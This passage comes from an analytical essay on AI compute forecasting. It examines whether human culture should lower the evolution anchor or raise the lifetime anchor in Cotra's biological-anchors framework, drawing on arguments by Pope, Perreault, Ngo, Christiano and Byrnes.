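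Finally, a FLOP of cultural search isn't equivalent to a FLOP of genetic search. Gabora (2013), in *Cultural Evolution as Distributed Computation*, calls genetic search breadth-first because it generates many solutions at random, a few of which happen to work. She calls cultural search depth-first because people generate few solutions but choose them by analysis or by association with something they already know. Gabora tested part of this idea in a computer model whose agents invent actions and imitate their neighbours. Agents that could chain steps of thought together kept finding better actions without limit, while those restricted to single steps settled on a fixed set. Gabora admits that the model is crude. Its new actions were predictable, and none opened the way to new kinds of invention, as the car did for the seat belt.

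The 1e35 FLOP estimate may overstate the useful search because it includes duplicated and forgotten work, but it may also leave out some search done through experiments in the world. Nobody has quantified these effects, so we can't tell whether the estimate is too high or too low overall.

### Measuring culture's speed

Another approach is to estimate how much faster culture works than genes. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, does this from first principles in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). He begins by noting that when an animal dies, the many small adjustments its brain made while learning are lost. Only the genes carry over, and natural selection has shifted those slightly. Humans also pass on part of what they learned, so the next generation starts with better material to learn from.

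Pope supposes that a brain makes two updates per second and that a generation lasts 20 years, which gives about 1.2 billion updates per generation, compared with one for evolution. If only 1/10,000 of what each generation learns enters the lasting stock of culture, culture still advances roughly 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution.

Pope's explanation of why culture is fast is much stronger than his estimate of how fast it is. He regards the inputs to the estimate as conservative, and he thinks a brain's update probably accumulates information better than an evolutionary one. But he treats an adjustment in one brain as comparable to a generation of natural selection across an entire species, and it isn't clear that they are. His fraction of 1/10,000 is also a supposition, and the estimate is proportional to it. At one in a million, culture would be about 1,200 times faster than genes,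 and at one in a billion the two would be about equally fast. The 1 in 10,000 in the table above is a share of thinking, whereas Pope's is a share of the information learned, so neither figure supports the other.

Charles Perreault, the anthropologist who dated the start of cumulative culture, used data on mammals instead. In *Cultural evolution accelerated human range expansion* (2026), he asked how much biological evolution a group of mammals would normally need to spread as widely as humans have. He compiled range maps for nearly 6,000 land mammal species and grouped them into genera, families and orders (Arizona State University, *How humans took over the planet*, 2026). He then modelled how the size of a group's range relates to its age, number of species and variation in body size.

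A typical mammal lineage would have taken about 88 million years to cover as much land as humans do. Humans did it roughly 300 times faster, in about 300,000 years. Scientific American's *Humans conquered the planet 300 times faster than genetic evolution can explain* adds that the mammal lineage would have split into some 2,200 species in the process, while humans remained a single species.

This estimate rests on better data than Pope's, but it measures territory, and it attributes the whole difference between humans and other mammals to culture. Alex Mesoudi, who studies cultural evolution at the University of Exeter, welcomed the attempt to put a number on a vague claim but noted that cooperation, language, individual intellect or a mix of these could be responsible instead. His objection affects how much credit culture should get, because a defender of the evolution anchor would say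 that natural selection supplied individual intellect.

Perreault's older study, *The Pace of Cultural Evolution* (2012), compares culture and biology more directly and finds a much smaller difference. It uses 573 rates of change for artefacts, such as the length of arrowheads and the thickness of pots, and 503 for the bodies of animals. Both kinds of change look slower when measured over longer periods, partly because reversals cancel out, so he compared them over equal intervals. A typical artefact dimension changes by 2.2% in one year and 42% in a thousand years, while a typical animal dimension changes by 1.4% and 6%. Expressed as rates, cultural change is about 1.5 times as fast as biological change over one year and nearly 6 times as fast over a thousand. Extending his fitted trend to 300,000 years gives about 17 times, though that goes far beyond what his artefact data can support.

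Traditions can also go largely unchanged for centuries. Japanese smiths made swords by essentially the same steps for nearly 700 years. The width of an arrowhead is a poor measure of how much its maker knew, so these rates may badly understate the growth of knowledge.

The three results are 100,000 for learning, 300 for territory and somewhere between 1.5 and 6 for the dimensions of objects. Averaging them would be meaningless because they describe different things. We also can't use any of them to convert evolutionary computation into cultural computation, because a process that is 300 times faster doesn't necessarily use 300 times fewer FLOP.

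### A whole population's experience

Jacob Cannell, who has long argued that the brain is a general-purpose learning machine, describes culture as expanding the data humans can learn from. An animal learns from roughly one lifetime of experience, while a human who inherits a culture draws on the experience of a whole population over time. Cannell writes this as N × T, where N is the number of people and T is the time over which they have been passing on knowledge. He regards the change as an abrupt, one-time transition, comparable to the step from single-celled to multicellular life.

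Measured in lifetimes, N × T is the number of people who have ever lived, about 1.2e11. Multiplying one lifetime's computation by this number gives the 1e35 FLOP of all lifetimes, so Cannell's formula and the calculation above describe the same quantity, his in terms of data and the other in terms of computation. His formula is more useful to a forecaster because data can be copied. Repeating 1.2e11 lifetimes of thought would take all 1e35 FLOP again, but copying the results takes almost no computation.

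In the formula, N × T measures the pool of experience from which cultural inheritance comes. Nobody can take in 1.2e11 lifetimes of experience during one, and a person with a rich culture has no more waking hours than a person without. A child receives only a tiny selection of the results. For example, the procedure for long division fits on a page, though many people spent a very long time working it out. This is closer to Pope's description, in which each generation supplies the next with higher-quality training data.

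Cannell also holds that human brains have no important architectural advantage over other primates' brains apart from scale, and that a human raised by animals would be only a smart animal. If he is right, this matters a lot for the evolution estimate, but the data formula doesn't depend on these claims.

### Evolution, culture and lifetime as levels of training

In *Comments on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*, David Roodman (2021) objected that Cotra spread her probability over several frameworks that contradict one another. He thought the anchors should fit together, since in his view they all measure the same thing. Cotra took a weighted average of their probability distributions, but the standard Bayesian procedure for combining several uncertain measurements of one quantity is to multiply the distributions together and rescale the result.

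Averaging and multiplying the distributions can give very different answers. If the lifetime anchor (median 1e28 FLOP) and the evolution anchor (median 1e41 FLOP) are both normal distributions on a logarithmic scale with equal spread, averaging them produces two humps, one at each median. Multiplying them produces a single hump halfway between, at about 3e34, a value that may be very unlikely under both distributions. Its closeness to the 1e35 for culture is a coincidence. Roodman acknowledged that this result looks weird. He wanted forecasters to look for the least implausible way of reconciling the frameworks, rather than do a mechanical calculation.

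Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum, replying to *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, thought Roodman had misread the anchors. Cotra gives some probability to the first transformative model being a short-horizon model and some to its being a long-horizon model. It can't be both, so multiplying the two distributions makes no sense. Multiplying them would be right only if the anchors were separate pieces of evidence about a single requirement.

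The commenters are right about the statistics, but their objection doesn't apply to Roodman's constructive proposal, a model with two levels of training. At the inner level, a network adjusts its parameters, as an animal does when it learns while growing up. The outer level adjusts the hyperparameters, the settings that determine how the learner learns, such as its size, its layout, and how strongly it reacts to each new experience. AI researchers make these adjustments by trying out designs, and evolution made them in nature. Each complete inner training run, with its huge number of small updates, is one step of the outer search. In this model, lifetime learning happened within evolution, so the two aren't rival hypotheses.

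Culture can be added as a third level between evolution and lifetime learning. Natural selection sets how a brain learns, a community changes what its members can learn from, and learning during a lifetime sets the connections in an individual brain. Unlike the outer search in Roodman's model, culture passes on what individuals learn, so each generation can start from what the last one found.

| Level | What changes | Computation in nature (FLOP) | What an AI developer pays for |
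|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution | How the learner learns | 1e41, all animals | The search for a good design |
| Culture | What the learner learns from | Up to 1e35, all human brains, plus experiments in the world | Only knowledge that nobody has recorded or found |
| Lifetime | The learner's parameters | 1e24, one brain | A full training run |

These figures overlap, so adding them up would count the same thinking more than once. The 1e35 consists of 1.2e11 lifetimes at 1e24 each. It is a negligible part of the evolution total, so subtracting it can't correct that estimate for culture.

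A developer always has to supply the lifetime level of computation, because the model has to be trained. That training may well take more than 1e24 FLOP, for the reasons Cotra gave.

At the evolution level, engineers do the work that natural selection did. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Steven Byrnes compares the human genome to the code that programmers write for training and running an AI, and a person's lifetime of learning to the training itself. Nothing in that comparison corresponds to evolution, since programmers write the code on purpose. They still have to experiment, and Byrnes guesses that 10 to 100 full training runs would be enough to find good settings. At 1e24 FLOP per run, that is 1e25 to 1e26 FLOP. Pope would probably give a lower estimate. He points out that OpenAI predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with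 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute, and he doubts that all the tuning for GPT-4 used as much compute as the final run. Both judgements concern methods that engineers already roughly understand. If brain-like learning depends on settings that nobody would think to try, the search could take far more runs.

The compute needed for the culture level depends on whether people have written down what they found. Where they have, a developer trains a model on the record, and the lifetime row already includes that compute. The engineers also learned calculus, programming and chip design from other people, and the FLOP count of a training run includes none of the thought behind those subjects.

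A developer with no record of human knowledge would also have to carry out the search that produced it. In that case, 100 runs at 1e24 FLOP would no longer be enough. A single simulated history might take somewhere between 1e31 and 1e35 FLOP, and the simulated people would need a world to experiment in. Every developer has some human knowledge to start from, but a good deal of craft knowledge has never been written down, and for discoveries that nobody has yet made, the developer has to do both the computation and the experiments.

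## Does culture make the evolution estimate too high?

People who say that culture makes the evolution estimate too high often conflate three arguments. The first is that culture completed the development of human intelligence, so a forecaster should subtract culture's contribution. The second is that natural selection only had to produce a good social learner, and a developer could aim for one directly with less compute. The third and most radical is that AI training resembles evolution so little that 1e41 FLOP is no guide to how much compute it needs.

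Subtracting culture's share changes the estimate by one or two per cent. The other arguments can justify lowering a best guess by several orders of magnitude, but most of that reduction comes from engineers having better methods than natural selection, and would apply even if culture had never mattered.

### Subtracting culture's share

The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees parted roughly 7 million years ago. Suppose that genes did nothing useful after that, and that culture produced every mental difference between a person and the last common ancestor. Henrich and Muthukrishna don't go this far, since they think natural selection was enlarging the brain for part of that time. Using Cotra's figure for the computation of all animals, the amount to subtract is:

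7e6 years × 3.2e7 seconds per year × 1e25 FLOP/s ≈ 2e39 FLOP

2e39 FLOP is about 2% of 1e41, but the real share is closer to 1% because Cotra rounded down the age of nervous systems, and 7 million years is 1.2% of the unrounded 600 million. Subtracting 2e39 leaves 9.8e40 FLOP, which still rounds to 1e41. If effective compute grows by a factor of 3.6 to 10.7 a year, a developer would reach 9.8e40 FLOP three to six days before reaching 1e41.

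Even this overstates culture's share, because nematodes performed most of the 2e39 FLOP. If a million of our ancestors had been alive at every moment since the split, each with the 1e15 FLOP/s of a modern brain, together they would have performed 2e35 FLOP, or two millionths of the full evolution estimate.

An earlier starting date makes little difference. Erdil dates general intelligence to ten million years ago, which Ahuja and Schmidt note is about when our line split from the gorillas'. The period since then is still only 1.7% of the history of nervous systems. To lower the estimate by one order of magnitude, culture would have to account for 90% of that history, or the last 540 million years. That goes back to the start of the Cambrian period, when most of the main animal groups first appear as fossils, long before culture began.

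The subtraction is so small because the estimate counts all neuron firing, whatever it led to. A million years in which worms barely changed adds as many FLOP as a million years in which apes evolved into humans. Even if culture supplied nearly all of the difference between a chimpanzee and a physicist, removing it would still leave the estimate at 1e41 FLOP. The small share therefore isn't evidence that culture contributed little.

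### An easier target

Paul Christiano made a better argument in *Takeoff speeds*, a 2018 essay about how abruptly AI will improve. Richard Ngo quotes it at length and tests it in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020). Some people reason that AI might leap ahead suddenly because humans pulled far ahead of chimpanzees within a few million years. Christiano replied that natural selection had not been favouring technology, science or culture in chimpanzees, because their survival depends mostly on other abilities. So there may have been simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture, but natural selection never spread them.

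He gives two reasons why selection might miss such changes. First, selection can't favour a trait now for the help it will give distant descendants. Second, culture is very useful to groups, but selection acts on individuals, who gain very little from passing their knowledge to the next generation. The wiki entry *Changing selection pressures argument* adds that selection in the human line did at some point begin to favour science or culture, and that this shift explains why humans pulled ahead so quickly.

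Christiano's conclusion was about the pace of AI progress, but his argument also applies to compute. If nearly all of the 1e41 FLOP went into animals that were being selected for traits other than social learning, a developer who rewarded social learning at every step should need less compute.

How much culture lowers the evolution estimate depends on why other animals lack it. Ngo thinks that chimpanzees have fairly good general cognitive skills, such as memory, and social skills, such as reading emotions, but seriously lack cultural skills: language, imitation and teaching. Parrots can pronounce words, yet no parrot species has developed even a primitive language. Ngo considers three explanations for why other animals lack culture and gives each a probability that he calls very rough.

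He gives 40% to the possibility that culture is of little use to an animal that isn't already clever and sociable. Work by Lewis and Laland suggests that the value of culture rises steeply with the accuracy of copying. If each learner copies a skill correctly 90% of the time, the skill survives about ten handovers on average, and at 95%, about twenty. A modest improvement in memory or attention could therefore make culture suddenly worthwhile. If this is right, rewarding culture in simple animals would achieve little, and a developer would first have to produce something like an ape.

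Ngo gives 45% to the possibility that culture would have been useful earlier but that selection didn't directly favour it. A speaker gains nothing from language without a listener, and the listener needs some reason to trust the speaker. He isn't fully convinced by this argument, because altruistic behaviour faced similar obstacles and seems to have overcome them by starting among relatives. But he finds it plausible that a few thousand years of strong artificial selection could give chimpanzees useful cultural skills.

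The remaining 15% goes to the possibility that cultural skills are too complex for a less capable mind to acquire. Human infants learn language very easily, for instance, and that ability may have required many other mental abilities first. In this case too, a developer would have to build most of an ape's mind before culture could begin.

So Ngo puts 55% of his probability on explanations in which culture can't begin until there is an advanced mind. Even under the more favourable explanations, which get the other 45%, a breeding programme that begins with chimpanzees wouldn't save much computation. A few thousand years of breeding would replace the last 7 million years of evolution, which account for the same one or two per cent of the total as before. The developer would still need an ape to start from, and nearly all of the computation in the estimate came before apes existed. Starting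 from the first mammals, about 200 million years ago, would still require two thirds of the total.

In the comments on *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo asked whether monkeys would reach a technological civilisation much more smoothly than our ancestors did if we kept breeding from those that seemed to be making the most progress towards one. He leaned slightly towards no. A commenter was confident that they would, and compared human evolution to a physicist who one day needs abstract algebra and picks it up quickly. Someone who had tested only the physicist's algebra would see a sudden leap, because the physicist had been studying something else until then.

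The physicist example is a good answer to people who expect sudden leaps in AI. But it counts against lowering the compute estimate, because years of physics made the algebra easy. Hundreds of millions of years of selection for eyes, memory and social life may have made culture easy in a similar way. If so, a developer can't skip the equivalent of those years just because selection was favouring other things at the time.

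Cotra already assumes something close to the easier target. She supposes that a transformative model needs some critical ability that natural selection favoured, such as learning from few examples. Her 1e41 FLOP was therefore a guess at the compute needed to produce a good learner. She didn't intend it to cover the invention of calculus, so the fact that people inherited calculus from other people is no reason to lower it.

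A developer could still use much less compute by simulating far fewer nematodes than natural habitats support. It would make sense to start with small brains, move on quickly, and use most of the compute on larger ones. If the search still worked with a millionth as many small animals, the estimate would fall by six orders of magnitude, to 1e35 FLOP. Nobody knows whether it would work. This reduction would come from a more efficient search, so it would apply whether the goal was an agent that learns from others or one that works things out alone.

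It also depends on developers choosing a good target. Ngo gives only a 30% chance that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful improvement to their AI systems. He points out that the field dismissed neural networks for years after Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons*, and that developers may reward whatever is easiest to measure, hoping that works. He also doubts that anyone who had never seen culture would have predicted how much it would help chimpanzees. Developers have the advantage of having seen it, though, as he says, the human example hasn't taught them much about how intelligence works.

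### Is evolution the wrong comparison?

Pope would drop the comparison with evolution altogether. He was arguing against the idea of a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly leap ahead as human abilities did. He attributes the human leap to culture, which let people pass on some of the learning that other animals lose when they die.

AI developers have no comparable waste to eliminate. To reproduce evolution's situation, they would have to train a model for billions of steps, delete it, make one small change to the design and start again from nothing. Instead, they put most of their compute into training one large model with gradient descent, which calculates after each batch of examples how to change every parameter to reduce the error. Natural selection uses much less information, since it depends only on which animals leave more offspring.

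Experiments with training in two nested loops support Pope. He cites Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, which used 10 to 40 times as much compute on its inner loop as on its outer one. In a later paper, researchers got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner loop's compute, and in some versions they removed the inner loop entirely. Pope concludes that no efficient AI project would have a gap between the two loops anything like evolution's.

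He compares evolution to a car company whose cars sometimes explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers learn nothing about their own cars from these explosions. He argues that once we understand why humans leapt ahead and see that AI development lacks the same cause, we should likewise stop using evolution to forecast AI at all. He thinks human learning within a lifetime is a more informative comparison, though he adds that being more informative than evolution is a very low bar.

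Pope doesn't calculate how his argument would change the 1e41 figure, but Cotra's other anchors give some idea. Her evolution, long-horizon and genome anchors all assume that the developer must train an ability that natural selection favoured, using lessons that last years. They differ in method. The long-horizon anchor replaces natural selection with gradient descent on a network somewhat larger than the brain, which lowers the median to 1e38 FLOP. The genome anchor uses a far more compact design, which lowers it to 3e33.

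| Change to the estimate | Result (FLOP) | Orders of magnitude below 1e41 |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract everything since the split from chimpanzees | 9.8e40 | 0.01 |
| Subtract everything since the first mammals | 7e40 | 0.2 |
| Train a brain-like network by gradient descent | 1e38 | 3 |
| Keep a millionth as many small animals, if that works | 1e35 | 6 |
| Train a genome-sized design by gradient descent | 3e33 | 7.5 |

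The reduction of three orders of magnitude is the easiest to defend. Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design anything as compact as the genome, since if it were easy they would probably have done it already to save compute. Byrnes also doubted the genome anchor, and in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021) he traces his case against the evolution analogy back to those doubts. If the genome is like code that people write, as he argues, its bytes shouldn't be counted as trained parameters. If he and Pope are right that engineers can design the learner themselves, the compute needed falls well below 1e38, and forecasters have to turn to the lifetime-based estimates.

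### What Pope's critics say

A long reply to Pope attacked his account of human evolution. Animals have many non-genetic ways to pass on what they gain in life. Parents teach, the young imitate, and beavers leave dams behind. In parts of a monkey's cortex, about 10% of neurons respond both when the monkey performs an action and when it sees another perform it, which looks like a lot of neurons to devote to imitation. If passing on knowledge was so valuable and animals already had the means to do it, why did they go so long without gaining such a huge benefit?

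A defender of Pope can answer that these channels already carried nearly as much as they could. Young chimpanzees learn what their mothers know but add little to it, so each generation knows about as much as the last. Imitation then gives a species a fixed advantage over what its genes alone would provide, while human culture lets knowledge keep growing. This answer is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why only one species got past the limit.

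The critic suggests that culture was a second evolutionary search. Once ideas could spread from brain to brain faster than they died out, they began to compete and improve, and this search found fire, symbolic language, and specialisation and trade. On this view, our ancestors may have long had the capacity to transmit more information and lacked only the first few ideas that made the rest possible.

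Comparing living humans with living chimpanzees can't settle this, because human genes have been adapting to culture for some ten thousand generations. The critic argues that the large differences between chihuahuas and wolves don't show that chihuahuas descend from unusually harmless wolves. Similarly, children's extraordinary capacity to absorb knowledge may be a result of culture rather than what started it.

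Others point to a second jump that came with farming. People with essentially modern brains lived without farming for most of their history, and began it only after the last ice age, when the climate became stable enough for reliable growing seasons. If civilisation depended on a stable climate, humans may have been intelligent enough for it long before it began. People who think humans took off at the minimum level of intelligence needed reply that ice ages come and go too fast for genes to change much in the meantime, so our ancestors can't have exceeded that level by much.

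The disagreement about farming matters for the speed of AI progress, but it hardly affects the compute estimate. If natural selection had produced a good enough brain a million years before anyone needed it, those extra years would account for 0.17% of the total compute. Farming is relevant mainly because it shows that a brain's potential can differ from what its owner can do. The evolution estimate covers the production of the brain, but people developed most of its uses afterwards, with at most 1e35 FLOP of human thought and many farming experiments.

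A commenter on Pope's essay raised a newer objection. Developers now train models to write out long chains of reasoning, and reward them when they reach the right answer. A long stretch of thinking that ends in a single reward is more like an animal's life under natural selection. Another commenter gave two reasons to resist the comparison. Training can adjust the model according to what it wrote along the way, whereas selection can't put an animal's experiences into its offspring's genes. The model also starts each chain with everything it learned before, while an animal starts life from scratch.

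The critics weaken Pope's explanation of why humans pulled ahead. They weaken his conclusion about compute less, because it rests mainly on how developers train models, which we can observe directly. Gradient descent keeps what a model has learned, whether human culture began with a wider channel for passing on knowledge or with a lucky idea. But if culture was a separate search, as one critic argues, training one network on its own may not reproduce what that search found. Developers would then need more compute wherever people haven't already recorded the results, though they still wouldn't need the compute to simulate worms.

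### Between evolution and childhood

Yudkowsky rejects the comparison for a more general reason. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he points out that a human brain runs on about 20 watts. Nobody would expect AGI to arrive once computers can draw 20 watts, because chips and brains obviously use energy in very different ways. He argues that they use computation just as differently, and that people accept the computation comparison only because they don't know how either one would use it.

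Yudkowsky also recalls somebody on the internet in about 2006 who added up the operations of every brain before modern humans, got roughly 1e43 (he says he has forgotten the exact figure), and announced that AGI was a long way off. That total is within a factor of about a hundred of Cotra's, but the agreement is weak evidence that either is right, since both come from adding up the same neurons. Yudkowsky objects to using such a total at all.

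The energy comparison shows that equal consumption doesn't imply equal results. It is a weaker objection to using the evolution estimate as an upper bound, which requires only that engineers be no worse than evolution at turning a resource into intelligence. Engineers might need far more than 20 watts, but they have plenty of power available. Whether 1e41 FLOP would be enough depends on how good their methods are, and some of the evidence on that comes from comparing those methods with evolution's.

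Scott Alexander reports in *Biological Anchors* (2022) that Yudkowsky eventually offered a comparison of his own, grudgingly and with some embarrassment. Yudkowsky thinks the right compute figure for training lies somewhere between evolution and a human childhood. Evolution stands for blind chance that eventually finds something good, and childhood for an intelligent mind learning as much as it can from each experience. He expects new methods to move AI training from the first kind of process towards the second.

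The range from 1e24 to 1e41 FLOP is nearly useless as an estimate because it covers almost everything anyone has proposed. Its midpoint on a log scale is about 3e32 FLOP, but nothing in Yudkowsky's argument favours the midpoint. The direction in which the argument moves the estimate, down from 1e41, is more informative. It agrees with Pope's account of gradient descent, and it means that 1e41 should become a worse guess each time researchers find a way to learn more from the same data.

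### Does 1e41 survive as an upper bound?

A best guess of 1e38 FLOP is compatible with an upper bound of 1e41 FLOP, because the bound requires only that a developer with 1e41 FLOP could succeed by some method. Better methods make success easier.

Strictly, a bound on the compute needed to produce human ability should include culture as well as evolution, since a newborn brain can't do long division. But all human thought used only 1e35 FLOP, which is too little to raise the bound noticeably. The real-world experiments that contributed to culture could still add time and cost.

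Christiano's argument creates a more serious problem for the bound. If selection didn't favour culture for most of its history, then human culture was partly a by-product, and a second run of the same length might produce very clever apes but no civilisation. A commenter on *Continuing the takeoffs debate* describes an extreme case, in which fifty mutations had to occur together and we are here only because they did, but thinks it unlikely. A developer could also reduce the risk by rewarding culture deliberately. Christiano's argument therefore suggests that a directed search would need less compute, but also that an undirected rerun of evolution would be less likely to succeed. The possible role of luck and Sempere's worry about simulating the environment remain the best reasons to think the bound could be too low.

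Ahuja and Schmidt call the figure a "soft upper bound", which seems right. They also report that another critic, Marius Hobbhahn, would cut the evolution anchor's weight from 10% to 3% because evolutionary algorithms are so inefficient. Reducing the weight is better than subtracting something for culture, since it keeps 1e41 as a ceiling while treating it as an unlikely answer. Moving the seven percentage points removed from the anchor to 1e38 would bring that part of the forecast forward by roughly three to five and a half years.

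## Does culture make the lifetime estimate too low?

One lifetime of computation is far too little if an AI has to repeat the search that led earlier generations to their discoveries. But if it can inherit their results, as a child does, it doesn't have to repeat that search.

AI developers can use whatever people have written down or recorded, so culture adds little to the lifetime estimate of 1e24 FLOP. An AI may still need much more compute than that, but mainly because it learns less efficiently than a child or lacks something evolution gave the child.

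### Counting the teachers

The lifetime estimate counts the computation done by the learner's brain but not by the brains of the people who teach the learner. Suppose two parents each give a child their full attention for four hours a day over 18 years, and a private tutor adds 1,000 hours a year for 13 years. That comes to about 66,000 hours of adult thought, or 2.4e23 FLOP at the brain's rate of 1e15 FLOP/s. Adding it raises the estimate from 1e24 to about 1.2e24 FLOP.

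It is hard to raise the lifetime estimate much further by counting teachers' computation. Byrnes points out in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) that raising a newborn to be a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much computation as one year of that engineer's work. Other adults would have to give the child 180 years of undivided attention to increase the computation for the upbringing tenfold.

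The teachers had teachers too, so if we count their education, we have no good place to stop until we have included everyone who ever discovered anything worth teaching. Counting all of them can add up to eleven orders of magnitude to the lifetime estimate.

| Whose thinking we count | FLOP | Multiple of one lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| The learner | 1e24 | 1 |
| The learner, two attentive parents and a private tutor | 1.2e24 | 1.2 |
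| The learner and nine adults attending day and night for 32 years | 1e25 | 10 |
| One ten-thousandth of all human thinking | 1e31 | 10 million |
| All human thinking | 1e35 | 100 billion |

The table's estimate jumps from 1e25 to 1e31 because it switches from the compute needed to learn existing knowledge to the compute needed to invent it. Every child has to be taught long division, but people had to invent it only once, or a few times in places that didn't trade. Adding all the compute used for the invention to each pupil's total would count the same thinking billions of times. Even if we divided all human thinking equally among the 1.2e11 people who have ever lived, each person's share would be one lifetime of thinking, and adding that to the lifetime estimate would only double it.

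A developer planning a training run pays for the learning and not for the invention.

### Why learning a result costs less than finding it

A four-digit bicycle lock has 10,000 combinations. A thief who tries them one by one needs about 5,000 attempts on average, while the owner can tell a friend the combination in two seconds. A fifth digit would make the thief's search ten times longer but add only one digit to the owner's message, so a learner saves more by being told an answer when it is harder to find by search.

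Most real searches are easier than this because the searcher can tell when they are getting closer. If the lock clicked at each correct digit, a thief would need at most 40 attempts. Bitter manioc is more like the silent lock, since a cook who skips a step may notice nothing wrong for years. Inheriting a result should therefore save the most searching where feedback is slow or misleading.

A learner still has to do some work to understand what they are told. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes observes that when he doesn't understand what somebody says, he notices and asks about it, and doesn't usually just start repeating the words. A student reading a proof has to follow every step, which can be slow, but doesn't have to try the approaches that failed.

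Machine learning has a similar practice called distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes cites the conventional wisdom that this gives better results than training the small model from scratch. He suggests that a learner needs room to keep track of a vast number of hypotheses, nearly all of them false, but that a much smaller model can hold the right ones once training has identified them. He offers this as an idea, without measurements. Developers must still train the large model first, just as earlier generations had to learn what human culture now passes on.

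The game of Go allows a rough estimate of how much compute imitating humans saves. Some Go programs learned by imitating human games and became not much worse than strong human players. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned from scratch by playing against itself. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* estimates that each tenfold increase in AlphaZero's compute moved it up by two to four standard deviations in the range of human skill. At that rate, a program that gained four standard deviations from human games would save a factor of 10 to 100 in compute.

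That is a guess about one program, and it doesn't come from comparing two identical programs trained with and without human games. Knowledge of Go is also unusually easy to rediscover, because the rules are enough to simulate the game perfectly, each game has a clear winner, and a computer can play millions of them. A developer who had to rediscover medicine would have none of these advantages, so inheriting medical knowledge should save much more.

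### Byrnes's defence

Byrnes defends the lifetime estimate in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, starting from assumptions he says he doesn't exactly believe. He supposes that human intelligence comes mostly from a learning algorithm very different from today's neural networks, that people could understand this algorithm but haven't yet, and that somebody eventually will. Under these assumptions, he thinks there is a more than 25% chance that training a transformative model would then cost less than $10 million.

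On these assumptions, most of Cotra's reasons for raising the estimate are no longer convincing. An AI that learns the way a brain does should need about as much experience as a brain, regardless of how much GPT-3 needed. Byrnes also thinks that Cotra counted the inefficiency of human inventions twice. The figure of 1e15 FLOP/s is already the compute needed to imitate a brain on computer chips, which he first estimated would draw about 200 kilowatts, compared with the brain's 20 watts. He therefore sees no sense in multiplying it by another thousand because human inventions generally waste more energy than living things do.

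He expects a good implementation to need less computation than the brain estimate. A laptop can multiply two numbers almost instantly, but would take far longer to do it by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator. Similarly, some animals have a ring of perhaps 30 neurons that produces a steady rhythm. A programmer who knew its purpose could replace a simulation of those neurons with one line of code for a sine wave.

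By 2023 Byrnes had put numbers on this in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*. He preferred 1e14 FLOP/s for the brain and reduced it by roughly another factor of 100 to account for sensible programming, though he says he gives no justification for that factor. Over a billion seconds, this comes to 1e21 FLOP. A commenter objected that graphics chips are good at dense blocks of arithmetic, while the brain's connections are sparse, so running a brain model on such chips would take more like 1e17 FLOP/s, or 1e26 FLOP over a lifetime. This difference of five orders of magnitude affects the lifetime estimate far more than whether we count the teachers.

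If Byrnes is right about the algorithm, experiments at this scale are already cheap. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* put the price of 3e23 FLOP, roughly a human lifetime of compute, at about $200,000 in 2025. At that price, the $10 million in Byrnes's scenario would have bought 50 such runs. But his argument depends almost entirely on his assumptions. His reply about experience works only for an algorithm that learns as efficiently as the brain, and cheap training runs don't help a developer who doesn't have one.

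### Did brains build culture without help?

Byrnes also points out in *Foom & Doom 1* that a single brain design, without modification, invented farming, science, computers and rockets, none of which has any obvious connection with life on the African savannah. Groups of people start companies and fly to the moon with no outside help to assign the tasks and keep the project on track. So human brains must be able to produce culture by themselves.

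This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that culture came from outside human brains and that a brain-like AI would lack some necessary ingredient, but it gives little support to the idea that one lifetime of computation is enough to recreate culture. Inventing farming and rockets took around a hundred billion brains, each starting with what earlier ones had left behind.

A commenter pressed Byrnes on this point, arguing that bright children can solve problems without going to school, but they still learn language and many habits by imitating adults, and they live among books and tools that other people made. The commenter knew of several brilliant people with little schooling, but none who had grown up without human contact. Language itself probably took centuries or millennia to develop, so even the right algorithm might produce nothing interesting without a suitable environment and somebody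 to imitate.

Byrnes answered by pointing to Nicaraguan Sign Language, which deaf children created when they had no grammatical language to learn from. Children have also turned crude mixtures of languages into full languages called creoles. These cases show that people can recreate at least one part of culture quickly. If 400 children needed ten years to create a language, their combined experience would equal about 125 of Cotra's lifetimes, or roughly 1e26 FLOP. That is a hundred times the lifetime estimate, but only a billionth of the compute used in all human thinking.

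Language may be a special case, though, because evolution may have prepared children's brains for it. There is no known case of a group of children inventing calculus in ten years. Creating a language also took a group, since a child with nobody to talk to has little use for a grammar.

Byrnes agreed that an algorithm needs an adequate training environment and reworded his essay to say so, but he doesn't expect one to be hard to provide. His example of a minimal environment is a simulated world where the young AI can move around and stack blocks, plus free access to the internet, especially YouTube. The internet contains a good part of human culture, so his low estimate for training doesn't depend on an AI recreating that culture. He and the commenter therefore disagree less about the compute needed than they seem to.

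### Is evolution the brain's real training?

Jesse Hoogland, an AI safety researcher, raised a different objection to using one lifetime. He was answering people who say that brains are far more efficient than computers. They tend to compare the energy it takes to train a model with the power a brain uses while awake, and these quantities don't have the same units. Hoogland argued that we should compare a trained model with a waking brain, or the model's training with evolution, which he considered the brain's training.

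Byrnes replied with his comparison between the genome and a programmer's code, which makes learning within a lifetime the better match for training a model. Hoogland called this a great point but added that Cotra's lifetime anchor, which he gave as 1e29 FLOP, was still four or five orders of magnitude above the compute used to train a model. That comparison doesn't work, because the 1e29 figure includes Cotra's allowance for AI learning less efficiently than a brain. Without that allowance, the compute for a lifetime falls between the training compute of GPT-3 and PaLM.

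One reader of Byrnes's essay suggested a compromise in which evolution does a kind of pretraining. Before an animal's eyes open, waves of activity sweep across its retina, and these may train the visual system on patterns that evolution has supplied. The brain would then be partly trained when the eyes open, whereas an AI model starts from random weights. This could explain why a lifetime of experience looks so small compared with what AI models need.

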